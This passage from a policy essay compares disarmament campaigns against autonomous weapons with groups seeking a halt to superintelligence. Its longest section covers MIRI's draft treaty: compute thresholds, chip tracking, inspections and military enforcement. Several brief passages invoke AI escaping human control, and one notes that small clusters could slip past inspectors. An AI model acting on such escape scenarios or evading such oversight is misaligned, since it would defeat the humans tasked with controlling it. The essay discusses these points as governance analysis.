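| A perfectly reliable autonomous weapon | FLI opposes it if it targets people (stated); ControlAI permits it (inferred) | Oppose it if it targets people (stated) | Accept it, with safeguards (inferred) |
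| A controllable superintelligence held by one democracy | Mostly oppose it (partly stated) | Oppose using it to select human targets (inferred) | Accept it, with safeguards (inferred) |
| A commercial race with no military use | Oppose it (stated) | No view on the race, but oppose some products (inferred) | Want it slower but still ahead of China (stated) |
| A state that halts frontier AI but deploys autonomous drones | FLI opposes drones that target people; ControlAI accepts them (both inferred) | Oppose drones that target people (stated) | Accept the drones, but oppose halting alone (inferred) |

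Disarmament campaigners object even to an autonomous weapon that would never malfunction or hit a civilian. Human Rights Watch has written that even weapons able to protect human life adequately could not respect human dignity. Amodei's stated objection is instead about reliability. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI is not reliable enough for them yet. He even offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. Perfect reliability would remove that objection, but not his fear of drone armies that carry out unlawful orders, since a tyrant would want weapons that always obey.

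The anti-race groups differ on this case. FLI would side with the campaigners, while ControlAI's exemption would allow the weapon. PauseAI's treaty would cover the weapon only if it ran on a general model above the treaty's limits.

If one democracy had a superintelligence it could control, this would remove the fear that drives most of the anti-race movement. Strategists who want to preserve a lead would be fairly content, since this is roughly the outcome they are working towards, and Amodei would add legal safeguards against abuse.

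Many opponents of the race would still object to a superintelligence that humans could control. Scher and colleagues warn that even an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. FLI's statement would still require public support for building it. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly by whether it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so their ban would apply however obedient the system was. But Miotti defines superintelligence as something no human can control, and would probably say that a controllable one is impossible.

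Disarmament campaigners have no published position on this case, but they would probably judge it by what the democracy does with its machine. They would have little objection to using it to design vaccines. If it were used to pick people to kill, they would object as strongly as if a dictatorship were doing it. So the campaigners and the anti-race groups might well protest against the same government, but they would want different concessions. A promise to keep the system out of targeting could satisfy the campaigners without satisfying MIRI's researchers.

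Anti-race groups oppose a commercial race to build the most capable general AI even if no army ever buys the result, because they consider an AI that escapes from a software company as dangerous as one that escapes from a military laboratory. Senator Bernie Sanders adds a political objection. His office quotes him as saying that the future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and this objection would apply equally if the companies sold only office software.

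Stop Killer Robots has extended its work somewhat into civilian AI. It complains that companies are introducing autonomous technologies without pausing to consider the consequences, and argues that "just because we can build something, it doesn't mean we should". A PauseAI supporter could make the same argument. But Stop Killer Robots objects to machines that sort people and decide what happens to them, however powerful those machines are. If two companies raced to build a better programming assistant, PauseAI would be alarmed because such systems speed up AI research, but Stop Killer Robots would have no particular reason to care. A race to sell police forces a crude program that predicted who would commit a crime would alarm Stop Killer Robots, without giving PauseAI much reason for concern.

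The last case is the hardest for anyone who thinks the movements are natural allies. A state fully complies with a halt on frontier AI, then deploys drones that find and attack soldiers on their own. PauseAI and MIRI would have what they asked for. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, suggests leaving military drones to other agreements because a treaty covering all AI would be infeasible. That is sensible advice for anyone whose priority is superintelligence, but it leaves others to deal with the drones.

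A state that halted frontier AI development but kept its autonomous weapons would not satisfy Stop Killer Robots, which exists to ban those weapons and never asked for the halt. Such a case is plausible. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that autonomous weapons are causing casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Neither country is a leader in frontier AI, so both would give up little in a halt, and it could leave the fighting unchanged.

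FLI would object to those drones on its own principles, and in this case it meets the definition of a natural ally. ControlAI would have to drop its exemption for defence to meet that definition.

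## Which kind of treaty each side needs

The Mine Ban Treaty has operated for almost three decades without the United States, Russia or China, and disarmament campaigners have learned to do without these governments' agreement. The anti-race groups need both the United States and China to join a halt on superintelligence, because it would probably fail if either refused.

### What a partial treaty can achieve

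A mine endangers the people who live near it, so removing it helps them even if other countries keep theirs. Suppose a hundred countries each lay mines that injure 50 people a year, and 80 of those countries join a ban. The ban prevents 4,000 injuries a year even though 20 governments ignore it, and each new member prevents another 50. Campaigners can therefore write a strict treaty with the willing governments first and spend the following decades recruiting the rest.

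A partial halt on superintelligence protects nobody in this way. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, it would also kill people in the countries that halted. A partial halt can still delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but everyone else carried on, they estimate that another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to reach superintelligence.

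A government also gives up more by joining a treaty to halt frontier AI than by joining a mine ban. Destroying its mines deprives it of a weapon but doesn't improve its neighbour's mines, whereas halting frontier AI may give its rival the lead. This is the assurance problem in the worked game. The contrast isn't absolute, since Finland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty once they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined it.

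Stigma might still help by making it harder to race. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Some of them would leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, if building superintelligence became as disreputable as making landmines. Politicians might also find it harder to boast about winning.

Stigma works best on things people can see, such as landmine injuries, and AI training runs happen out of sight in data centres. Stigma would also probably affect open societies more than closed ones. A movement that persuaded American engineers to resign but could not reach Chinese engineers might only change who was ahead, and those who want America to keep its lead would be right to object. Stigma could make Washington and Beijing more willing to negotiate, but it could not replace an agreement between them.

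Both movements can point to a CCW protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before such weapons had become common. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for stopping a technology in advance, but they note that it forbids only using and transferring the lasers. A government could build and store one without hurting anybody, whereas a superintelligence might be out of control before its owners had decided to use it. MIRI's agreement therefore has to prevent people from building one even by accident.

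### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft agreement in November 2025. Press reports have dated it to May 2026, probably because MIRI published its *Summary* (2026) that month, an informal digest of the same fifteen articles with the same numerical limits. The Scher and colleagues paper also appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, but the November text remains the full version. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, drawing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

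Members of MIRI's agreement would promise not to develop superintelligence, not to let anyone in their territory develop it, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who trains AI beyond the permitted limits without authorisation is trying to build it. The presumption deals with the objection that nobody can define superintelligence precisely, but it also forbids many harmless models.

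The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports all code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, when further training an existing model | Banned |

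The ceiling of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the limit that PauseAI proposed in 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, though people could keep using them. The ceiling is low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, and setting the limit too high could be fatal. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

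Inspectors can't observe computation directly, so the agreement controls the chips that perform it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house their chips in a registered and monitored facility. The limit is about as much computing power as MIRI expects a well-funded university laboratory to own. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a bigger data centre and use them remotely.

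The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is more practical because the industry depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. Members could usually buy chips from each other, but countries outside the agreement would usually be unable to buy any, which would give them a reason to join.

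Inspectors check how installed chips are used. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and heat, and rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results match. If they still can't tell permitted work from prohibited training, the owner has to switch the chips off. Better methods built into the chips might take another two to five years to develop.

Small clusters would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100 chips would need about four months, and 1,000 would need about 12 days. A government could therefore break the limit with a cluster that its rivals might never find, so counting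 chips isn't enough. Breaking the limit would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since companies have already trained larger models without disaster.

The agreement therefore restricts research too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The table below applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today.

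| Years of further progress | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After a little over four years, training the model would take fewer than 10²² operations, and anyone could do it without telling an inspector. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally wrong and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues would rather prohibit or supervise research on more efficient training, on better AI chips, and on training one model across many sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay legal.

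Restricting research is the hardest part of the plan to accept, and Scher and colleagues say it would normally be a bad idea. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put physicists under similar rules by making some nuclear research secret as soon as it was done. But a nuclear physicist still needs uranium to build a bomb, while a researcher who finds a much cheaper way to train AI can email it to a friend.

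MIRI found a precedent for nearly every part of the agreement, from the warship limits of 1922 to the missile inspections of the 1990s. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* warns against making too much of these precedents. Governments have done similar things "to some extent", which is a reason to take the idea seriously but not to call it normal.

The draft acknowledges serious drawbacks, including the loss of some useful AI, new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, and the end of the American lead. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, dismisses such proposals as unrealistic and ineffectual, and argues that an AI able to design a virus could also design the vaccine. The exemption for medical software only partly answers this objection, because a more powerful general model might find treatments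 that narrow software would miss. The loss is easy to justify if the chance of extinction is 10%, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would find the plan absurd.

It may also be getting late for the halt Scher and colleagues want, which would have to come before anyone trains AI that can largely automate AI research. Once such AI exists, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, with far more intrusive inspections. By September 2026 Amodei thought AI had already begun to speed up its own development. He may be exaggerating, but Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in November 2025, and it already needs checking against newer models.

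### Equal rules and unequal votes

The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ought to make disarmament campaigners wary, because that treaty has two classes of member. The five states that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament but kept their arsenals, while the other members promised never to acquire any. The campaigners behind the 2017 nuclear ban wanted the same rule to apply to every state.

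MIRI's draft agreement applies the same prohibitions to everyone. In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI argues that this makes non-proliferation a poor analogy, because non-proliferation mostly keeps dangerous technology away from terrorists and additional governments, whereas the agreement would also stop superpowers and their largest companies. MIRI prefers to compare it to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Hitler. That comparison is also imperfect, because Hitler was a visible enemy, while many officials in Washington and Beijing see superintelligence as a prize.

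The inequality is in who makes the decisions. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council, which acts by consensus, and each could veto anything the technical body decided. They could invite other governments to join their discussions, or eventually the council itself. Until then, a Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for two weeks would need written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one, under limits that Brazil had no vote on. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

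Another draft, which is undated, shares power more widely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every member one vote in an annual conference. The executive council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and decides most things by majority. Campaigners would find this much more familiar. But the other members could outvote the United States and China combined, so either might refuse to join.

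The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that equal rules and strict inspections can go together. It bans chemical weapons for every member, including the United States and Russia, and lets members demand inspections at short notice, a procedure that MIRI borrows. According to Scher and colleagues, governments have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the convention and verifiably destroyed most of them. It probably helped that few governments still considered the weapons essential. If the United States and China lost interest in superintelligence to the same extent, a treaty with equal rules would be much easier to negotiate.

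### Force as a last resort

Disarmament treaties rely on persuasion when a member breaks the rules or leaves. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention legally, and the remaining members could do little but object. MIRI's agreement would be much harder to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that time the other members could make sure it no longer had the means to build superintelligence. After leaving, it would be unable to buy advanced chips and could face the same measures as any other country suspected of building superintelligence.

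Under MIRI's proposal, a member accused of cheating has five days to answer. If the executive council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Given credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, members can restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or in an emergency, they can launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities responsible. They must limit the harm to others, explain their actions publicly and stop when the dangerous work stops. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

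Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the AI safety community, has objected to such ideas since 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres argues more broadly that people who see extinction as incomparably worse than any other disaster can justify almost any lesser one. Yudkowsky has replied that he meant lawful force by governments to enforce a treaty, not violence by individuals. The restrictions in MIRI's agreement are largely a legal version of this reply.

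The restrictions don't fully remove the problem Torres identifies. Suppose that bombing a secret project would start a war that killed 100 million people. If the project had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, letting it continue would kill 80 million people on average, so bombing it would be the worse choice. At 2%, the average would be 160 million, and bombing would seem justified. Nobody can measure the probability precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. The decision would depend on the attacker's own estimate, and the council would review it only afterwards.

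MIRI replies that states attack what they consider serious threats with or without a treaty. It argues that the agreement makes an attack less likely by providing inspections and a way to settle disputes before anyone panics. MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for legal military action. But without the Security Council's authorisation, Chapter VII allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and building a superintelligence is not obviously an armed attack. MIRI's agreement leaves the initial decision to use force to individual members.

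It is also unclear who would enforce the rules against a superpower. The council acts by consensus, so it could not confirm a violation by China unless China agreed. The United States would have to act alone, and the agreement would then look much like MAIM, with each country ready to sabotage the other's data centres. Force would be easiest to use against weaker countries, which have no vote on the council.

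Humanitarian campaigners would probably find the use of force the least attractive part of the plan, since many data centres are near cities. Scher and colleagues decided not to require moving the centres, partly because they expect governments could shut them down without much collateral damage. Campaigners might reasonably ask for a stronger assurance than this expectation.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

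The CCW can adopt a ban only if all 128 members agree, and its Seventh Review Conference ended without a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Before the conference opened on 16 November, the CCW's group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding one, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

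The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russian objections on procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions, and that negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. They agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument over two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, possibly that of a binding protocol.

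Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. António Guterres had wanted governments to finish one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wants new law found the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse. That seems fair, since the members have at least agreed to write something, but the three governments that opposed binding rules can block them again in 2028.

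At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States and others also blocked a treaty, and the members sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that a representative of Stop Killer Robots called the forum a dead end. The campaign suggested that willing countries might first reach an agreement among themselves and then put pressure on the rest, as countries had done with landmines. Five years later, some observers and former military officials similarly advised governments to prepare for a new process outside the convention.

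Leaving would be fairly easy. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country could block a treaty there, and states negotiated the nuclear ban that way. A few governments could also host separate talks, as Canada and Norway did. Not all 163 states would sign a strict treaty, but if most of the 100 that wanted binding rules in Geneva joined, it would start with wide support.

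Such a treaty would probably save fewer lives at first than the landmine ban did. Dozens of ordinary armies had stockpiles of mines to destroy, whereas the countries most opposed to binding rules on autonomous weapons include some of the main producers. It would also be harder to stigmatize governments for using these weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always reveal how involved a human was in an attack. A drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one steered by a soldier, so a government accused of using autonomous weapons could easily deny it.

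The case for leaving is still strong. A ban outside the CCW would stop the states that join it from building the weapons, and might make companies and allied armies reluctant to supply or use them. It could also slow their spread to armed groups and criminals, a danger the UN human rights office raised before the conference. The ban could do all this without Russia's signature. The main risk is that the big military powers lose interest in the CCW talks and stay out of the new treaty as well.

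### Whether anti-race groups could go ahead without everyone

The anti-race groups have no consensus forum to leave. The closest equivalent is MIRI's argument that an agreement could work without worldwide adoption, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Such a coalition could notice when an outsider was building a dangerous system and try to stop it. Miotti's coalition of strong countries would work in a similar way. Both plans would go ahead without unanimous support, as the landmine campaigners did. But the landmine campaigners went ahead without the great powers, whereas MIRI would start with them.

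A group of smaller countries could try to use the bottlenecks in chipmaking instead. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so their governments could in theory restrict the supply of new AI chips without waiting for Washington or Beijing. The countries that banned landmines had no comparable influence. But the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working, and Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain. Taiwan also depends on American protection. The smaller countries could therefore slow a race but probably not end it.

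MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and by each starting to track its own chips and research. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, share some information about their most powerful systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps. Lead-preserving strategists could support most of the early steps, which would be useful even if the later ones never happened.

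### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have begun something like the early steps. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up its AI to China while the United States was so far ahead.

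Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). He wanted to exchange views on testing advanced models before release and on keeping AI under human control, and to create the direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working yet.

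Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, five days after protesters in San Francisco had asked them to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. They announced nothing of the kind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its report shows how Beijing wanted the meeting to look. Anti-race groups and disarmament campaigners could both welcome the phrase about human control, but it does not commit China to the treaty that either group wants.

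Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on using some advanced chips and servers remotely, and China objected. MIRI's proposed agreement would also depend on controlling who can use advanced chips. But MIRI wants the United States and China to control access together, whereas Washington was using its controls against China.

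## What cooperation there has been

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, to ask him to support a new campaign against killer robots. Russell recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that he already sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and had spent more than a decade working on verification for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The email still puzzled him, because Human Rights Watch had always investigated atrocities committed by people and was now worried that a robot might shoot a child holding a toy gun. He suggested starting with a code of conduct for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

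Disarmament campaigners and people who fear an AI catastrophe have often been in contact since then, but some kinds of contact are stronger evidence of cooperation than others. An organisation that joins a coalition accepts its aims, and a donor gives up money it could have spent elsewhere. People who sign a joint statement commit themselves only to its text. A researcher can work for both causes without bringing the two movements closer, and people who speak at the same conference or carry similar placards may never have met.

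### Two reasons for one ban

In 2015 Russell addressed a CCW meeting in Geneva as an expert on AI. The arms control community, including Human Rights Watch, had been saying that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". All the components already existed. Russell thought an autonomous weapon was in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, because an army can accept a machine that works 80% of the time and send three in case some fail.

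Russell came to believe that the campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents like the one with the toy gun. American and British diplomats could reply that automation would make attacks more precise, and the debate would turn to accuracy. He was more worried about weapons that worked. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since nobody would have to supervise each one, somebody could release them all at once to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city.

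Russell did not expect moral arguments alone to persuade the governments that mattered, so in his speech he appealed to their self-interest by describing small autonomous weapons as cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction. He hoped they would reason like Richard Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the Americans and British, whom he most needed to persuade, did not. Russell suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who developed AI weapons.

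Russell and the campaigners wanted the same ban at this stage, but their different reasons affected what compromise each might accept. In late 2019 Max Tegmark of FLI invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston. The guests included AI researchers and people with military, diplomatic and arms control experience. After making no progress for a while, they considered a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

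Such a rule would outlaw the swarms that frightened Russell but let the major powers go on developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. It would also allow a tank that selected and shot soldiers without human approval, which the campaigners' treaty would ban because it targets people. Russell thought a limited ban would be better than nothing, but that governments would in effect be accepting that machines can decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would constantly push for smaller weapons. The guests were only exploring the idea, and FLI's published position is much closer to the campaign's. Still, anyone who mainly feared mass killing could reasonably have accepted the deal, whereas it would have required people mainly concerned with human dignity to give up their central point.

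### The letter, the film and the pledge

In July 2015, FLI organised an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), the letter was Russell's idea. He counted 4,667 AI researchers among the signatories, including almost all the field's leaders, and nearly 27,000 other people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

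Within about a week, Peter Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* cited the letter in support of a treaty. Asaro, who is now vice-chair of Stop Killer Robots, called the campaign "our coalition" in the article, which Scientific American also published. The campaign had only 54 member organisations at the time. Most of them knew about weapons and their victims, so the support of thousands of people who built AI was valuable, especially when diplomats doubted that the weapons were possible.

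Russell then had the idea for *Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI paid for. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter to an audience; in the other, unknown attackers use the quadcopters against the US Congress and university students. The film premiered at the November 2017 CCW meeting and soon had millions of views online. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled an attack drone called the Kargu earlier that year. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

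*Slaughterbots* has little to do with superintelligence. Russell made it partly to stop newspapers from illustrating the subject with the robot from *The Terminator*. He thought this image made people expect a conscious machine that hated humanity, which he had never considered a real problem. The quadcopters in his film obey their owners perfectly, so a viewer could finish it wanting a weapons treaty and still believe that fears of AI escaping human control were nonsense.

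In 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2018). Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. FLI lists Article 36, the New Zealand branch of Stop Killer Robots and the United Nations Association in Britain among the organisations that signed. Two years later, Amnesty International UK (2020) encouraged its student groups to ask their university departments to sign too. This is better evidence of cooperation than a list of famous signatures, because Amnesty helps run Stop Killer Robots and had to decide that the pledge would help its own campaign.

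The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also used the humanitarian tradition in its own appeals. Health workers who signed a 2019 letter, which appears on FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page, pointed to their profession's history of campaigning against inhumane weapons and to medical associations' calls for bans on nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The letter had 276 signatures, far fewer than the researchers' letter. In 2017, FLI also gathered scientists' signatures in support of the UN talks on a nuclear ban.

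### Membership and money

No AI safety organisation sits on the nine-member steering committee of Stop Killer Robots. It is unclear whether FLI has ever been an ordinary member, but ordinary membership would be weak evidence of an alliance with disarmament campaigners. The campaign's *Member organisations* page lists groups as varied as Quakers, a Stockholm hackerspace and the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society. By joining, FLI would endorse a treaty that it already supports publicly.

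The clearest financial link dates from 2015, when Heather Roff of the University of Denver won part of the $10 million Musk had given FLI for AI safety research. Her project was with Article 36, the British weapons-law specialists. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, Roff and the group planned to build a dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons and use it to study which functions armed forces had already automated and how people kept control of them. They also planned to bring together computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and diplomats to work out what meaningful human control should require, and to pass the results to the governments negotiating in Geneva.

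With this grant, an AI safety organisation paid for work on the disarmament campaigners' most important concept. Article 36 was also a significant partner. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2022), when Human Rights Watch gave up coordinating the campaign in March 2021, its staff began working under Article 36's guidance. However, Roff won the grant as a university researcher, and Article 36 did not say how much of the money it would receive, if any. Funding a research project is also a much smaller commitment than funding a campaign.

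Most of Stop Killer Robots' own budget came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in both of the last two reporting years. The campaign's *Annual Report 2024* names one other source, a private Japanese donor called United Peace International. Neither year's report lists FLI as a donor. The reports do not name the people or organisations whose money the foundation passed on, so FLI could be one of them, though there is no particular reason to think so.

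The sums are small enough that FLI could make a large difference. Stop Killer Robots started work as an independent body in August 2025, and from then to the end of the year it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent roughly 480,000. Its small grants programme, which pays for much of the campaigning in individual countries, distributed $232,280 between June 2024 and March 2025 for national work in 26 countries and for regional projects. The campaign said its priority for 2025 was to find a wider range of donors and secure multi-year funding.

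The Future of Life Institute (FLI) approved a single grant of $350,000 that July to the Peace Research and Education Program, whose main investigator is Marine Ragnet (*Peace Research and Education Program*, 2025). The programme's name suggests that FLI still has some interest in peace work, but the grant is not evidence of support for Stop Killer Robots. The grant was about 1.5 times the total the campaign had distributed in small grants over those ten months, so if FLI has not been funding the campaign, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

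The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page gives some idea of where else FLI has been looking for allies. The highlighted grants supported, among other things, a faith-based AI initiative in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, a film company and fellowships for people starting careers in European AI policy. None of the projects described belongs to a humanitarian disarmament campaign. The page lists only a selection of grants, but they are consistent with the broad coalition of churches, trade unions and conservatives that FLI assembled for its Pro-Human declaration in 2026.

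### Working at the United Nations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does much of what a disarmament organisation does. It publishes a monthly newsletter on autonomous weapons, a guide for diplomats new to the subject, and a database of weapons that companies are developing or selling. In its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*, FLI told the UN that it had taken part in the 2021 meetings of the CCW's expert group and in the review conference at the end of that year. The Austrian foreign minister had also invited FLI to address a conference on human control of weapons. In September 2020, FLI had hosted a consultation on AI and peace, and concluded that governments needed to go beyond guiding principles and involve companies more.

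Stop Killer Robots and FLI were both in Vienna in April 2024, when Austria hosted representatives of 144 states at the largest meeting on autonomous weapons ever held outside the UN. Stop Killer Robots had worked with the Austrian government to encourage states to attend, and it held its own forum for campaigners alongside the conference. The forum's speakers included Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work on the landmine ban. FLI's Emilia Javorsky attended a panel at the main conference. The two organisations were clearly working on the same treaty, but more than a thousand people attended the conference, so her presence doesn't show that they had planned anything together.

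FLI and the campaigners have also reached similar conclusions about tactics. Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, two of FLI's founders, told Computer Weekly that binding measures in the CCW were highly unlikely, and Aguirre said that states should negotiate a new treaty in the UN General Assembly instead. Russell also expected the talks to move there. Many campaigners agreed, and the CCW's failure in November 2026 gave all of them another reason to try the General Assembly.

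The best recent evidence of practical cooperation is a forum held in New York in September 2026, two months before that conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it cosponsored the forum with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former political leaders. At the forum, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding instrument to begin in Geneva in November. The Red Cross guards its neutrality carefully, so its decision to cosponsor an event with FLI suggests that it considered FLI a serious participant in weapons diplomacy. FLI did not name Stop Killer Robots as a cosponsor.

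FLI had worked with The Elders before, in February 2024, when they published an open letter asking world leaders to deal with the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. People who worry about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, typically group these dangers together. A disarmament campaigner might well sign such a letter, but would more likely write one about a single weapon and its victims.

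### The Rome Declaration

Another meeting covered both subjects, with no obvious role for FLI. From 14 to 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates met nuclear experts, religious leaders, AI workers and representatives of the AI industry on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that grew out of Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, was an organising partner. It also belongs to Stop Killer Robots. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that the participants discussed AI in nuclear command, autonomous weapons, and the danger of wars escalating at "machine speed".

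Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted what became known as the Rome Declaration. Its full text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), begins by warning that a dangerous AI race has started in the middle of a worsening nuclear arms race, and that both need disarming. The participants called on governments, companies and international organisations to make possible a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", using verification and tests by both the companies and outsiders. They also said that nobody should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and stop it.

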